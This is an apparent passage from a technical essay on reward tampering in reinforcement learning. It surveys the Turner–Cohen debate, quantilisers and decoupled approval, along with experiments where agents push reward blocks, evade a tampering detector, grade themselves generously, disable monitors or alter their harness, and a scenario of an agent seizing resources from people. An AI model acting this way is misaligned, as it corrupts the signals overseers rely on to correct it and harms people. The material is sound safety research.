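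Alex Turner generalises from this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he doesn't expect most trained networks to be reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. An agent could meet this behavioural definition without representing reward anywhere. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the everyday word suggests something that the agent enjoys.

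Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The network's computations at those moments probably concern rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen those computations. The robot may later work out that the button drives its training. But it has never acted to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason for it to start.

Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of each state's value and repeatedly passes value back from each state to those that lead to it. Eventually a huge reward on the far side of the world raises the value of setting out towards it. Turner replies that real agents don't meet the conditions of such theorems. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and people don't cross the world to take cocaine just because it would be extremely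 rewarding.

Another argument is that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced people who want many other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. By the same reasoning, a designer can't conclude from selection alone that the robot wants to do the task.

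If Turner is right, some trained reinforcement learners will behave more like observation-utility maximisers than reward-output maximisers. A robot that has come to want tidy rooms can foresee that seizing the button would train it to want button presses, and that it would then tidy fewer rooms. It leaves the button alone for the same reason the realistic agent declined an easier utility function.

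But the realistic agent also resisted its owner's corrections, and the trained robot may do so too. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button, if only to stop updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse. So the robot might guard the button even if it had no interest in reward.

Turner states several limits to his claim. In a note added in 2023, he restricts the essay to model-free policy gradients. He agrees that AIXI is explicitly a reward maximiser, though he doubts that training pushes any real system towards AIXI. He also expects trained agents to care about reward to some weaker degree, as many people seem to. If a network trains on many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, training strengthens the skills for each task only some of the time, while a habit of seeking reward could help in all of them.

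A similar problem arises when researchers use reinforcement learning to model people. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on reward. It should be simple enough to correspond to an innate signal that drives learning, but it should also be what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner argues that in artificial systems, reward drives learning but is not what the agent is trying to achieve.

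### Goals that feedback can't rule out

In October 2022, the disagreement came up in the comments under Demski's post "Stable Pointers to Value". Demski conceded that it isn't true by definition that trained reinforcement learners aim at reward. But he worried that no feedback can penalise a model that aims at the reward process itself, because such a model does whatever the process rewards.

Mistakes by the reward box even favour such a model, just as mislabelled examples of bridges favoured the wrong concept. A policy that aims at clean rooms may lose reward whenever the box scores the room wrongly, while one that aims at a high output from the box doesn't. Even a perfect box wouldn't favour the policy that aims at clean rooms, because the two would earn equal reward.

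Turner replied that the order of training matters. Training starts with a particular network and changes it a little at a time, rather than comparing every possible policy and keeping the best one. The effect of each change depends on what the network already does. He predicts that an agent will first come to aim at something that has accompanied reward, such as tidy rooms, and that by the time it can think about its own training, it will have a reason not to become a reward optimiser. He advises keeping the button away from a system until the system can foresee the effects of pressing it.

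Demski and Turner could both be right, since Demski is discussing which goals the data can exclude and Turner is discussing which goal the network acquires first. But if safety depends on the order in which the network acquires goals, someone has to find out what that order was, and the reward record won't show it. A robot that wants tidy rooms and one that wants high outputs from the reward box can leave identical records until they are able to reach the box.

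A system that keeps learning might also reinterpret rewards it received long ago. At first, it might take them as evidence that people want tidy rooms. Once it understands how the box works, it could see that the same rewards fit equally well with its goal always having been a high output from the box. This is a danger mainly for systems that treat past rewards as evidence about their goal, as value learners do. A system that past rewards simply trained to want tidy rooms doesn't use those rewards to work out what its goal is.

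### An agent that investigates its reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make the opposing case in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022). Cohen explains its main thought experiment in a podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, on Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is an accurate measure of how good the world is. Engineers point a camera at the display, convert the picture into a number and send that number to an agent as its reward. Engineers can give a chess program the rules of chess, but they have no equivalent rules to give an agent in the real world, so the agent has to learn what its reward depends on.

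Two models fit the agent's experience equally well. In the distal model, the reward depends on the number the box displays, while in the proximal model it depends on the number the camera records. The agent could tell them apart by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and honest work earns 0.6 a step. If the distal model is right, the agent loses at most 0.6 by running a one-step test with the paper. If the proximal model is right, it can leave the paper in place and earn 1,000 instead of 600. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal model a probability of more than $0.6/400.6$, or about 0.15%.

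The full argument has six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias towards the distal model.
4. An experiment to separate the two models costs little according to both of them.
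5. If people can't conceivably find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at a game, provided winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to the test with the sheet of paper, or to something less obvious with the same purpose. The last two concern what the agent does once it knows that its reward follows the camera. According to the University of Oxford's account of the research paper, the predicted result is that the agent outcompetes people for resources such as energy and leaves them none for growing food. Like the ten-day robot that rewired its box and then locked the door, the agent wants to make sure that nobody interrupts its reward.

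If Turner is right, the first assumption may fail, because an agent that doesn't care about reward might never form hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen replies in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He grants that an agent could earn enormous reward at chess just by trying to win. But suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. In its first attempts at a game, it has to work out from the reward what counts as success, so to do well it must form theories of what produces reward, test them, and act on the best one. Cohen argues that an agent that performs well across many such settings must be able to pursue reward deliberately, and that, having found this works, it would consider doing the same elsewhere.

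A person at an unfamiliar arcade machine also uses the score to work out the rules, and may try to raise it without wanting points for their own sake. Cohen doesn't think this matters, because in his view an agent that learns from the reward what success is, and then pursues success, is deliberately optimising reward.

He seems to be right while the game lasts, but the motive matters once the player finds a way to edit the score. A player who wants a cash prize has a reason to edit it, while one who wants to get better at the game doesn't. The video-game example shows that a capable agent needs to be *able* to investigate the source of its reward, but Cohen still has to show that the agent would use this ability against the task.

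Both sides also appeal to human psychology. Turner takes the fact that people usually don't wirehead as a sign that agents can protect the values they learn. Cohen replies that people also have drives they didn't learn from reward, such as attraction to others before any romantic experience. He suspects that some of our instincts cancel the appeal of easy rewards. If so, an artificial system without those instincts might not show the same restraint. Neither argument is strong, because nobody knows how much of that restraint is learned.

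In the same essay, Cohen considers people who deploy such agents without trying to avoid the six assumptions. He gives at most a 10% chance that every one of their agents would still break at least one assumption, and says the estimate is deliberately optimistic. The figure expresses his confidence in the argument and isn't based on measurement.

### Systems that plan with a learned model

Turner and Cohen are partly discussing different kinds of system. Turner's essay concerns systems trained with model-free methods, which adjust a policy directly without building an explicit model of what each action leads to. Such a network might still learn to plan internally. Cohen has in mind a model-based agent, which learns to predict the consequences of its actions, including the reward, and then searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

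The model-based method looks like Dewey's reward-output rule, but whether it matches depends on what the predictor has learned. Suppose a cleaning robot's predictor learns from 1,000 ordinary days of camera pictures and rewards. Nobody touched the reward box during those days, so the predictor may have learned only that clean pictures earn 1 and dirty pictures earn 0. If so, when the robot simulates rewiring its box and then idling, the simulated pictures are dirty and the predictor gives them 0. The robot effectively plans with a copy of the original box, as an observation-utility maximiser would.

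Suppose someone knocks the casing and the box then outputs 1 for a filthy floor. If the robot keeps learning, its predictor may learn that reward also depends on the state of the box. The robot then has the information it needs to plan as a reward-output maximiser, even though its planning algorithm hasn't changed. Engineers could prevent this by freezing the predictor, but the predictor would then also keep any mistakes about clean rooms.

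### Language models that satisfy their graders

Language models trained with reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026 have often got high marks from automated graders without doing what their users wanted. The models in Hudson's experiments, for instance, usually disabled their monitor when told they could, so models will evidently take extra steps to pass a test.

Some critics of Turner take this behaviour as evidence that reward is the goal. But a model might exploit a test because training strengthened that habit, or because it read the prompt as an instruction to make the tests pass. It might also be working out what the grader will accept, though it could still be pursuing a good grade as a means to another goal. High scores on an exploitable test don't separate reward from the task. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to offer a model each without the other, as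 in Turner's definition of a reward optimiser.

### When the planner finds the box's mistakes

Suppose a system fits the observation-utility rule exactly and its observations are accurate. It has no reason to rewire its box, but it still searches for the future that the box rates highest, and the box's ratings may be wrong. For example, if the box grades pictures on a scale, some arrangement of rubbish in a certain light might score higher than any clean room.

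Turner develops this objection in "Don't align agents to evaluations of plans" (2022). He considers a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If the designers want diamonds, they train the grader to estimate how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they train the actor to find plans that the grader rates highly. Even if the actor's training works perfectly, the actor pursues high estimates rather than diamonds. If one plan would yield a thousand diamonds and the grader estimates it correctly, while another would yield ten but the grader estimates a million, the actor chooses the second.

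Judging plans with today's grader, instead of predicting tomorrow's, removes the actor's gain from changing the grader. The actor can still exploit the mistakes that the grader already makes.

Turner would rather have an agent whose values help determine which plans it thinks about. In a follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, he argues that such an agent uses its values to guide its search, without looking for plans that merely score well by those values. An agent that wants diamonds thinks about mines and laboratories. It doesn't look for the thought that would most excite its liking for diamonds, just as someone who wants a million dollars doesn't look for the best way to convince himself that he has it. If the agent understands its own thinking, it will avoid inputs that might fool it, because being fooled would leave it with fewer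 diamonds. Turner concludes that its values don't need to withstand every possible trick.

Critics replied that this replaces one problem with another. A capable agent that selects its plans strongly for a grader's estimate may fool the grader. If it instead selects for values it acquired in training, those values may be slightly wrong, and it can then do harm without fooling anyone, as the robot that valued bare floors did when it threw away its owner's letters. Nobody has a reliable way to instil the right values.

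The objection also matters less where the evaluation is exact. The rules of Go determine who has won, so no amount of search will find a win that the rules score incorrectly. A reward box for a clean house or a better world can only estimate what its designers want, and the harm from its errors depends on how large those errors can get.

### Choosing among ten thousand plans

Suppose a robot compares 10,000 plans. Each plan has a true value $V$, and the box gives it a score $S=V+E$, where $E$ is the box's error. If $V$ and $E$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

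On average, the highest of 10,000 normal draws lies 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 3.85 × 1.41 = 5.4. Since value and error vary equally, they contribute equally to a high score on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S]=\frac{S}{2}$$

The winning plan is therefore worth about 2.7, which is half its score, and the other half is error. With a perfect box, the robot would have found a plan worth 3.85. A random plan would be worth 0 on average, so the robot still does much better than chance.

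Heavy-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are rare but not negligible, lead to a different result. Suppose the box always overrates a plan by at least 1, and the chance that it overrates a plan by more than $x$ is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. The largest error among 10,000 plans will typically be around 100. True values rarely fall outside the range from −4 to 4, so they have almost no influence on which plan scores highest. Plans with a large score $s$ have an average true value of only about $3/s$, which is about 0.03 for a score of 100.

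| Plans compared | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

A longer search finds better plans when the errors are normally distributed, but with these heavy-tailed errors, going from 100 plans to a million makes the result worse because the longer search mostly finds larger errors. The chosen plan is still no worse than a random one in this model, since value and error are independent. If the plans the box overrates also tend to do damage, the robot would do better to pick at random.

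A robot that knew how its box's errors were distributed could correct for this. With normally distributed errors, it would halve every score and still choose the same plan. With heavy-tailed errors, it would stop trusting the highest scores, because a plan that scores 3.5 is worth about 1 on average, far more than one that scores 100. But the correction requires a model of the box's errors, so the robot would be ranking plans with that model rather than with the box alone.

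### Searching less

A realistic agent might consider only two or three plans. With normal errors, the best of three plans scores about 1.2 and is worth 0.6. The agent gives up most of the benefit of searching, but it has fewer chances to find a serious mistake.

One critic of Turner's argument pointed out that the safety of this approach depends on where the three plans came from. If they are ordinary ideas about cleaning, the robot has considered only three plans that the box could misjudge. But if a network proposed them after training on millions of the box's scores, the training has already done much of the search for high-scoring plans, and the box might badly overrate all three.

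Jessica Taylor's "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization" gives an exact way to limit the search. The designer supplies a base distribution, a reasonably safe way of generating plans, such as sampling the plans that people would come up with. A quantiliser ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks a plan at random from that fraction.

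This procedure can make any plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So if $c$ is a cost that is never negative, even one that the designer hasn't thought of, its expected value obeys

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

Suppose ten of the 10,000 plans would flood the house, and the box mistakenly rates those ten above all the others. Each plan is equally likely under the base distribution, and the remaining plans have the normal values and errors described above.

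| Method | Average value if no plan floods the house | Chance of choosing a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 2.7 | 100% |
| Pick from the top 1% | 1.9 | 10% |
| Pick from the top 10% | 1.2 | 1% |
| Pick at random | 0 | 0.1% |

By choosing from the top 10%, the robot gives up more than half of the maximiser's gain and reduces the chance of a flood from 100% to 1%. This still isn't safe if the robot has to choose many times. Over 100 independent choices, it has a 63% chance of flooding the house at least once.

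The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If 5% of the plans people came up with would flood the house, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% could choose a flood every time. Cohen's essay similarly exempts agents from its criticism if their designers keep them close to a policy that imitates people. Such agents are safer partly because they rarely do anything a person wouldn't do, which also makes them less useful for problems no person has solved.

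## Experiments on judging by current values

A controlled test of the current-function rule needs two agents with the same task, learning algorithm and opportunity to tamper. One learns from whatever the reward box outputs, and the other learns from the box as it was before anyone could tamper with it. Most of the experiments below include only the first kind of agent, so they show that tampering occurs but can't show that judging by the current function prevents it.

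### Early demonstrations

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents small approximations of AIXI that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, an agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later observation contains a reward of about $10^{16}$, close to the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser until it is within six steps of the sensor tile, then goes straight to that tile. After that, every action earns the same reward, so the agent does nothing useful.

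Whether the agent tampers depends on how far ahead it plans, as with the ten-day cleaning robot. The demonstration doesn't include an agent with a fixed utility function, so it illustrates the reward-output rule but doesn't test the alternative.

In *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the reward box is a pair of blocks that the agent can push. The agent collects apples in a simulated 3D room, and the distance between the blocks represents its reward. The agent can read its reward only from the blocks. Pushing one block falsifies the next reading, while pushing the other falsifies every reading from then on. The simulator also keeps the true score, which the agent never sees.

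A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), reports what different agents did in such a room. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the blocks' reading was ever wrong by more than 10. An ordinary reinforcement learner tampered in 78% of episodes and averaged a true score of 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent whose reward bypassed the blocks.

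The researchers then trained a network to recognise tampering and penalised the agent whenever the network detected it. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, which the network often missed. Soares and colleagues had predicted this kind of result when they objected to penalties for blocking the off switch.

Decoupled approval worked much better. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and the training algorithm uses only that rating. In these experiments, the supervisor was a network that had learned the task from the true rewards.

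Suppose that pushing a block adds 50 to the next rating. An ordinary learner credits the 50 to the push. A decoupled learner credits it to whichever action it happened to ask about, and it chose that action independently of the push. If $c$ is the false bonus and $k$ is the action it asked about, the bonus changes the expected policy-gradient update by

$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=0$$

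The second factor is always zero when the policy itself chooses $k$, so on average the bonus doesn't make any action more likely. This holds only if tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about. If the agent could forge a high rating for one particular action, the bonus would make that action more likely.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward bypasses the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
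| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |

The figures are averages over only two training runs. The last two agents differ only in decoupling, so the fall from 18% to 6% is due to decoupling. The larger fall from 78% to 18% comes from approval, because an agent that maximises its approval one step at a time has no reason to walk across the room to reach the blocks.

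Uesato and colleagues say decoupling is also a key idea in current-reward-function optimisation, for which they cite Dewey. In both designs, an action can't raise its own score by corrupting the score. But the decoupled agent doesn't score possible futures with a function it holds, so the experiment supports a related idea rather than the observation-utility rule.

### Filtering what an agent learns

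*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) came closer to a direct test. Its method, MCVL, adds a filter to an ordinary learning algorithm. The algorithm stores its experiences in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state.

The agent maintains two learned functions. The reward model predicts the immediate reward for an action, and the value function predicts the total from then on. If $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ of a simulated run, and $\hat q_n$ is the predicted total from step $n$ onwards, the run's score is

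$$\hat G=\hat r_0+\gamma\,\hat r_1+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1}+\gamma^n\,\hat q_n$$

When a new experience arrives, the method works as follows:

1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the agent stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the agent makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of steps. One copy trains on the buffer alone, and the other also trains on the new experience.
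3. It simulates both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with $\hat G$, using the reward model and value function it has now.
4. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The real agent then takes a training step on its buffer, which updates both learned functions.

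An observation-utility maximiser uses its current function to choose among plans, whereas MCVL uses the agent's current function to choose what to learn from and leaves the choice of actions to the ordinary algorithm. An MCVL agent may therefore step on a tampering tile by chance and collect the false reward, but it does not then learn from that reward. An observation-utility maximiser that understood the tile would step on it only if the tile lay on the way to something it valued.

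Opryshko and colleagues treat each new experience as a modification that the agent can accept or decline. The closest theoretical counterpart is the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, who did not count ordinary learning as self-modification.

### Box Moving

The simplest test environment shows how the filter works. An agent moves up or down a column, and stepping on an up-arrow or a down-arrow moves a box in that direction. The designers want the box to go up. When it reaches the top, it jumps back to the centre.

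The agent first trains for 1,000 steps in a safe version and learns to push the box upwards. It then moves to the full version, where a cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5. An agent can collect this reward repeatedly by using the down-arrows, so an ordinary learner ends up pushing the box the wrong way.

When the MCVL agent first receives the 5, its reward model has predicted a very different reward, so the check begins. Each copy trains for 500 steps. The copy that includes the new experience learns to go after the 5, while the other continues to push the box up. The agent then simulates each copy 20 times for 30 steps. Its current reward model was trained on the safe version and assigns no value to the false reward, so the copy that goes after the 5 scores lower and the agent discards the new experience.

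In a control version, the reward of 5 comes from a cell at the top, where collecting it doesn't interfere with pushing the box up. The reward is just as surprising, but learning from it doesn't lower the score, so the agent accepts it. A simpler filter that rejected every surprising reward also discarded useful information, and the agent using it never reached the best policy.

The length of the forecast matters. Opryshko and colleagues found that comparing the agent before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent the hack. One step hardly changes the policy, and by the time the policy does change, the value function and reward model have already learned to rate the new behaviour highly. An agent that forecasts only one update ahead resembles the ignorant agent, which can't distinguish between its options.

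### The margin of twice epsilon

Let $J^*(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy by the designers' standard and $\hat J(\pi)$ the agent's average score for it. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$ for the policies under comparison. Write $\pi^+$ for the policy that results from learning the new experience and $\pi^0$ for the one that results from ignoring it. Then

$$\text{accepting implies } J^*(\pi^+)\ge J^*(\pi^0)-2\epsilon$$

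$$\text{rejecting implies } J^*(\pi^+)<J^*(\pi^0)+2\epsilon$$

The margin is $2\epsilon$ because the agent might overrate one policy by $\epsilon$ and underrate the other by $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=1$ and both policies score 10, their true values could be 9 and 11. The filter therefore never accepts an experience that lowers true performance by more than $2\epsilon$, and never rejects one that raises it by more than $2\epsilon$.

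With exact simulation and enough simulated runs, the error is at most

$$\epsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\epsilon_Q$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and value function. In Box Moving, $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$, so the bound is about $15.7\,\epsilon_R+0.21\,\epsilon_Q$. A reward model that is never wrong by more than 0.05 and a value function that is never wrong by more than 1 give $\epsilon=1$ and a margin of 2. The rewards in this task lie between −1 and 1 after scaling, so no policy can be worth more than 20.

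Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller, because the same estimator scores both policies and many of its errors should cancel. But $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in any situation, including those that arise only through tampering, so assuming it is small means assuming that the reward model already scores those situations roughly correctly.

The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. If each of ten accepted experiences lowers the true value by 1, the agent loses 10 in total, even though no single loss exceeds a margin of 2. Theorem 16 ruled out losses adding up this way for realistic agents that always choose optimally, but it doesn't apply to an agent with an approximate estimator.

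### Seven tasks

The study used four gridworlds and three simulated robots, each with a source of reward that the designers didn't want the agent to pursue.

| Task | Source of false reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell that pays 5 and leads the agent to push the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut that costs less when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
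| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch that makes a rock pay 10 instead of −1 |
| Reacher, a robot arm | A hidden region that pays 50 if the arm's tip stays there for 15 frames |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | A sensor fault that pays for hard impacts at speed |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | A sensor fault that pays for running fast with its front close to the ground |

Rocks and Diamonds adapts the grid that Everitt and colleagues used to compare agents that consider or ignore future changes. For each task, Opryshko and colleagues compared MCVL with the same learning algorithm without the filter, that algorithm trained on the true reward, and an agent that stopped learning after pretraining. They ran each agent with ten random seeds.

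The unfiltered agents learned to exploit the false rewards. In all seven tasks, MCVL performed about as well as the agent trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks it did much better than the agent that had stopped learning, so the filter wasn't just preserving the behaviour from pretraining.

A common alternative is to penalise an agent for departing from a policy known to be safe. The researchers checked whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward above both the safe policy and the hacking one. In Rocks and Diamonds they found none for any of the ten seeds, because a penalty strong enough to deter the hack also deterred improvement over the safe policy.

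Pretraining on hack-free experience was essential. Without it, an MCVL agent behaved like an unfiltered one, because its current function gave it no basis for rating the false reward as bad. In Box Moving, the agent avoided the hack with some seeds after 100 steps in the safe version and with all ten after 300, although with most seeds it had not yet learned the best policy. The robots needed no safe version, because random movements rarely trigger the faults and so could supply the early experience.

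For the gridworlds, the researchers had to build a copy of each environment without the opportunity to tamper, which they could do only because they knew where that opportunity was. An engineer who doesn't know how an agent might tamper can't be sure that the agent's early experience is free of tampering.

The filter also became less reliable when the full environment looked unfamiliar. In Absent Supervisor, raising the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only what the agent saw, but the reward model's predictions became much less accurate and the agent caught fewer harmful experiences.

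Tomato Watering reproduces the problem of the delusion box. Once the agent reaches the bucket, its observations show watered tomatoes everywhere. If its simulations show the same thing, going to the bucket scores very well by the current function. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a world model that included which tomatoes were really wet. Hibbard's solution also depends on such a model, but his agent has to learn it.

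In the main experiments, the agent ran its simulations in the true environment for all seven tasks. A separate test, in Box Moving only, replaced the true environment with a model learned from 50 episodes of random actions, and the filter still worked. The researchers left learned models of more complicated worlds to future work.

Forecasting made training take 1.8 times as long on Reacher, 3.0 times as long on Ant and 4.2 times as long on HalfCheetah. The slowdown depends mainly on how often a surprising reward triggers the check.

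### A frozen reward model without the filter

Opryshko and colleagues removed the filter to find out how much it contributes. They froze the reward model at the end of pretraining, let the agent learn from every experience, and replaced each observed reward with the frozen model's prediction. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, and all three robot tasks.

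Comparing the unfiltered agent with the frozen-model agent is the study's most direct test of the distinction. Both use the same learning algorithm and have the same pretraining, but the unfiltered agent learns from the rewards it receives, while the frozen-model agent learns from an earlier reward function applied to the same events. This is the difference between $B_t$ and $B_1$ for the cleaning robot. When the cell at the bottom of Box Moving gives a reward of 5, the frozen model still gives it the old score, so the frozen-model agent has no reason to go there.

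The five successes therefore support Dewey's central claim in trained systems, though these systems don't plan as his agents do. Forecasting doesn't seem to be what prevents tampering in most of these tasks, since an agent that doesn't forecast and uses much less compute did as well on average. On HalfCheetah, however, three of that agent's ten seeds fell below the worst seed trained on the true reward, compared with one for MCVL.

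The result is less informative about how hard it is to obtain a good function. If the frozen model already agrees closely with the true reward, training on it is almost the same as training on the true reward, and success is nearly guaranteed. Pretraining produced a good enough function in five small tasks, but it might not where the goal is harder to learn.

In Absent Supervisor, the function was wrong because a supervisor was always present during pretraining, so the model had never seen the grid without one. In the full version, the frozen-model agent's true performance collapsed, and nine of its ten seeds did worse than the worst seed trained on the true reward. Its observed reward also stayed low, which suggests it was pursuing the model's mistakes. The same thing happened in one Ant run, where the predicted return rose far above what the robot could achieve. Both are small, measured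 examples of a planner exploiting its evaluator's errors.

MCVL started Absent Supervisor with the same flawed model and still performed well, so the filter helps there. The frozen-model agent also did badly in Tomato Watering, but that comparison is unfair because only MCVL had the accurate world model.

A frozen model also can't learn about real new rewards, such as the reward of 5 for the top cell in the control version of Box Moving. The filter lets the agent's values change, but only in ways that aren't worse by its current values. If those values are already wrong, both methods preserve the mistake. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent circles to collect boosts instead of following the track. If the reward model already rewards collecting boosts, the filter accepts every experience that makes the agent better at it.

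### Tampering that doesn't pay

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied agents that tamper even when doing the task would earn more. An agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three artificial needs, each a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, and it earns extra reward for relieving them. If $D_t$ is the sum of the squared needs at step $t$, the extra reward is the amount by which $D$ falls. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, these rewards add up to

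$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T\le 0.75$$

because $D_0=3\times0.5^2=0.75$ and $D_T$ can't be negative.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that resets all three needs to zero. An agent that uses it immediately collects the full 0.75, but can never get more than that without reaching the goal. In each of 200 sampled layouts, at the settings Metoyer used to train agents with the reset, the best plan found for reaching the goal was worth at least 1.46 and used the reset once or twice on the way.

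A reward-output maximiser in Dewey's sense would therefore tamper briefly and still do the task. The trained agents reached the criterion for solving the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset, they reached it in every run. The experiment shows that a trained reinforcement learner can tamper without following the reward-output rule, and can earn less reward than an agent that followed the rule. It doesn't test judging by the current function as a remedy, because none of its agents judge that way.

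A follow-up, Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), tested whether a better choice of reward would help. An automated search used 1,560 training runs to find rewards for needs that helped agents learn their tasks. None of those runs included a reset action, which lets the agent tamper. When Metoyer added one to the key-and-door task, the average success rate over training with one selected reward fell from 0.829 to 0.136, so choosing a reward that worked well without tampering did not protect against it.

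### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when a language model controls its own reward. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

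The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model answered and received an external score as its reward. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its answer between 0 and 1, but the reward was still the external score. In the self-grading condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The self-grading models soon gave themselves nearly full marks. On summaries, Llama's reward approached 1 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 in the honest condition, where they didn't. Ordinary overconfidence therefore accounts for about 0.55 of the gap, and control of the reward for the remaining 0.37 or so. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, self-grading models inflated their grades by only about 0.20. Mistral kept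 an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn both to do the task and to overstate its results.

The two conditions with grades used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade determined the reward. This is good evidence that giving a model control of its reward causes it to inflate its grades. It doesn't show that the models wanted reward, because the training algorithm makes any rewarded output more likely and high grades were always rewarded.

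The experiment also does not test judgement by a current function. That would require a fourth condition, in which a copy of the model frozen before training grades each answer. The trained model could not raise its reward by grading more generously, but it might learn to write summaries that the frozen copy overrates.

### Agents that change their own code

Metoyer also cites Denison and colleagues, who found that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. The consequences could last longer in agents that rewrite their harness, the software around them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent keeps its changes from one round to the next, so a corrupted measurement can become permanent and affect every later improvement.

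In Everitt and colleagues' model, each version of an agent chooses its successor. In a similar situation, an engineer could apply the current-function rule by testing each proposed version with the tests as they stood before the change. An agent would then gain nothing by disabling a test, though it could still exploit any mistakes in the old tests.
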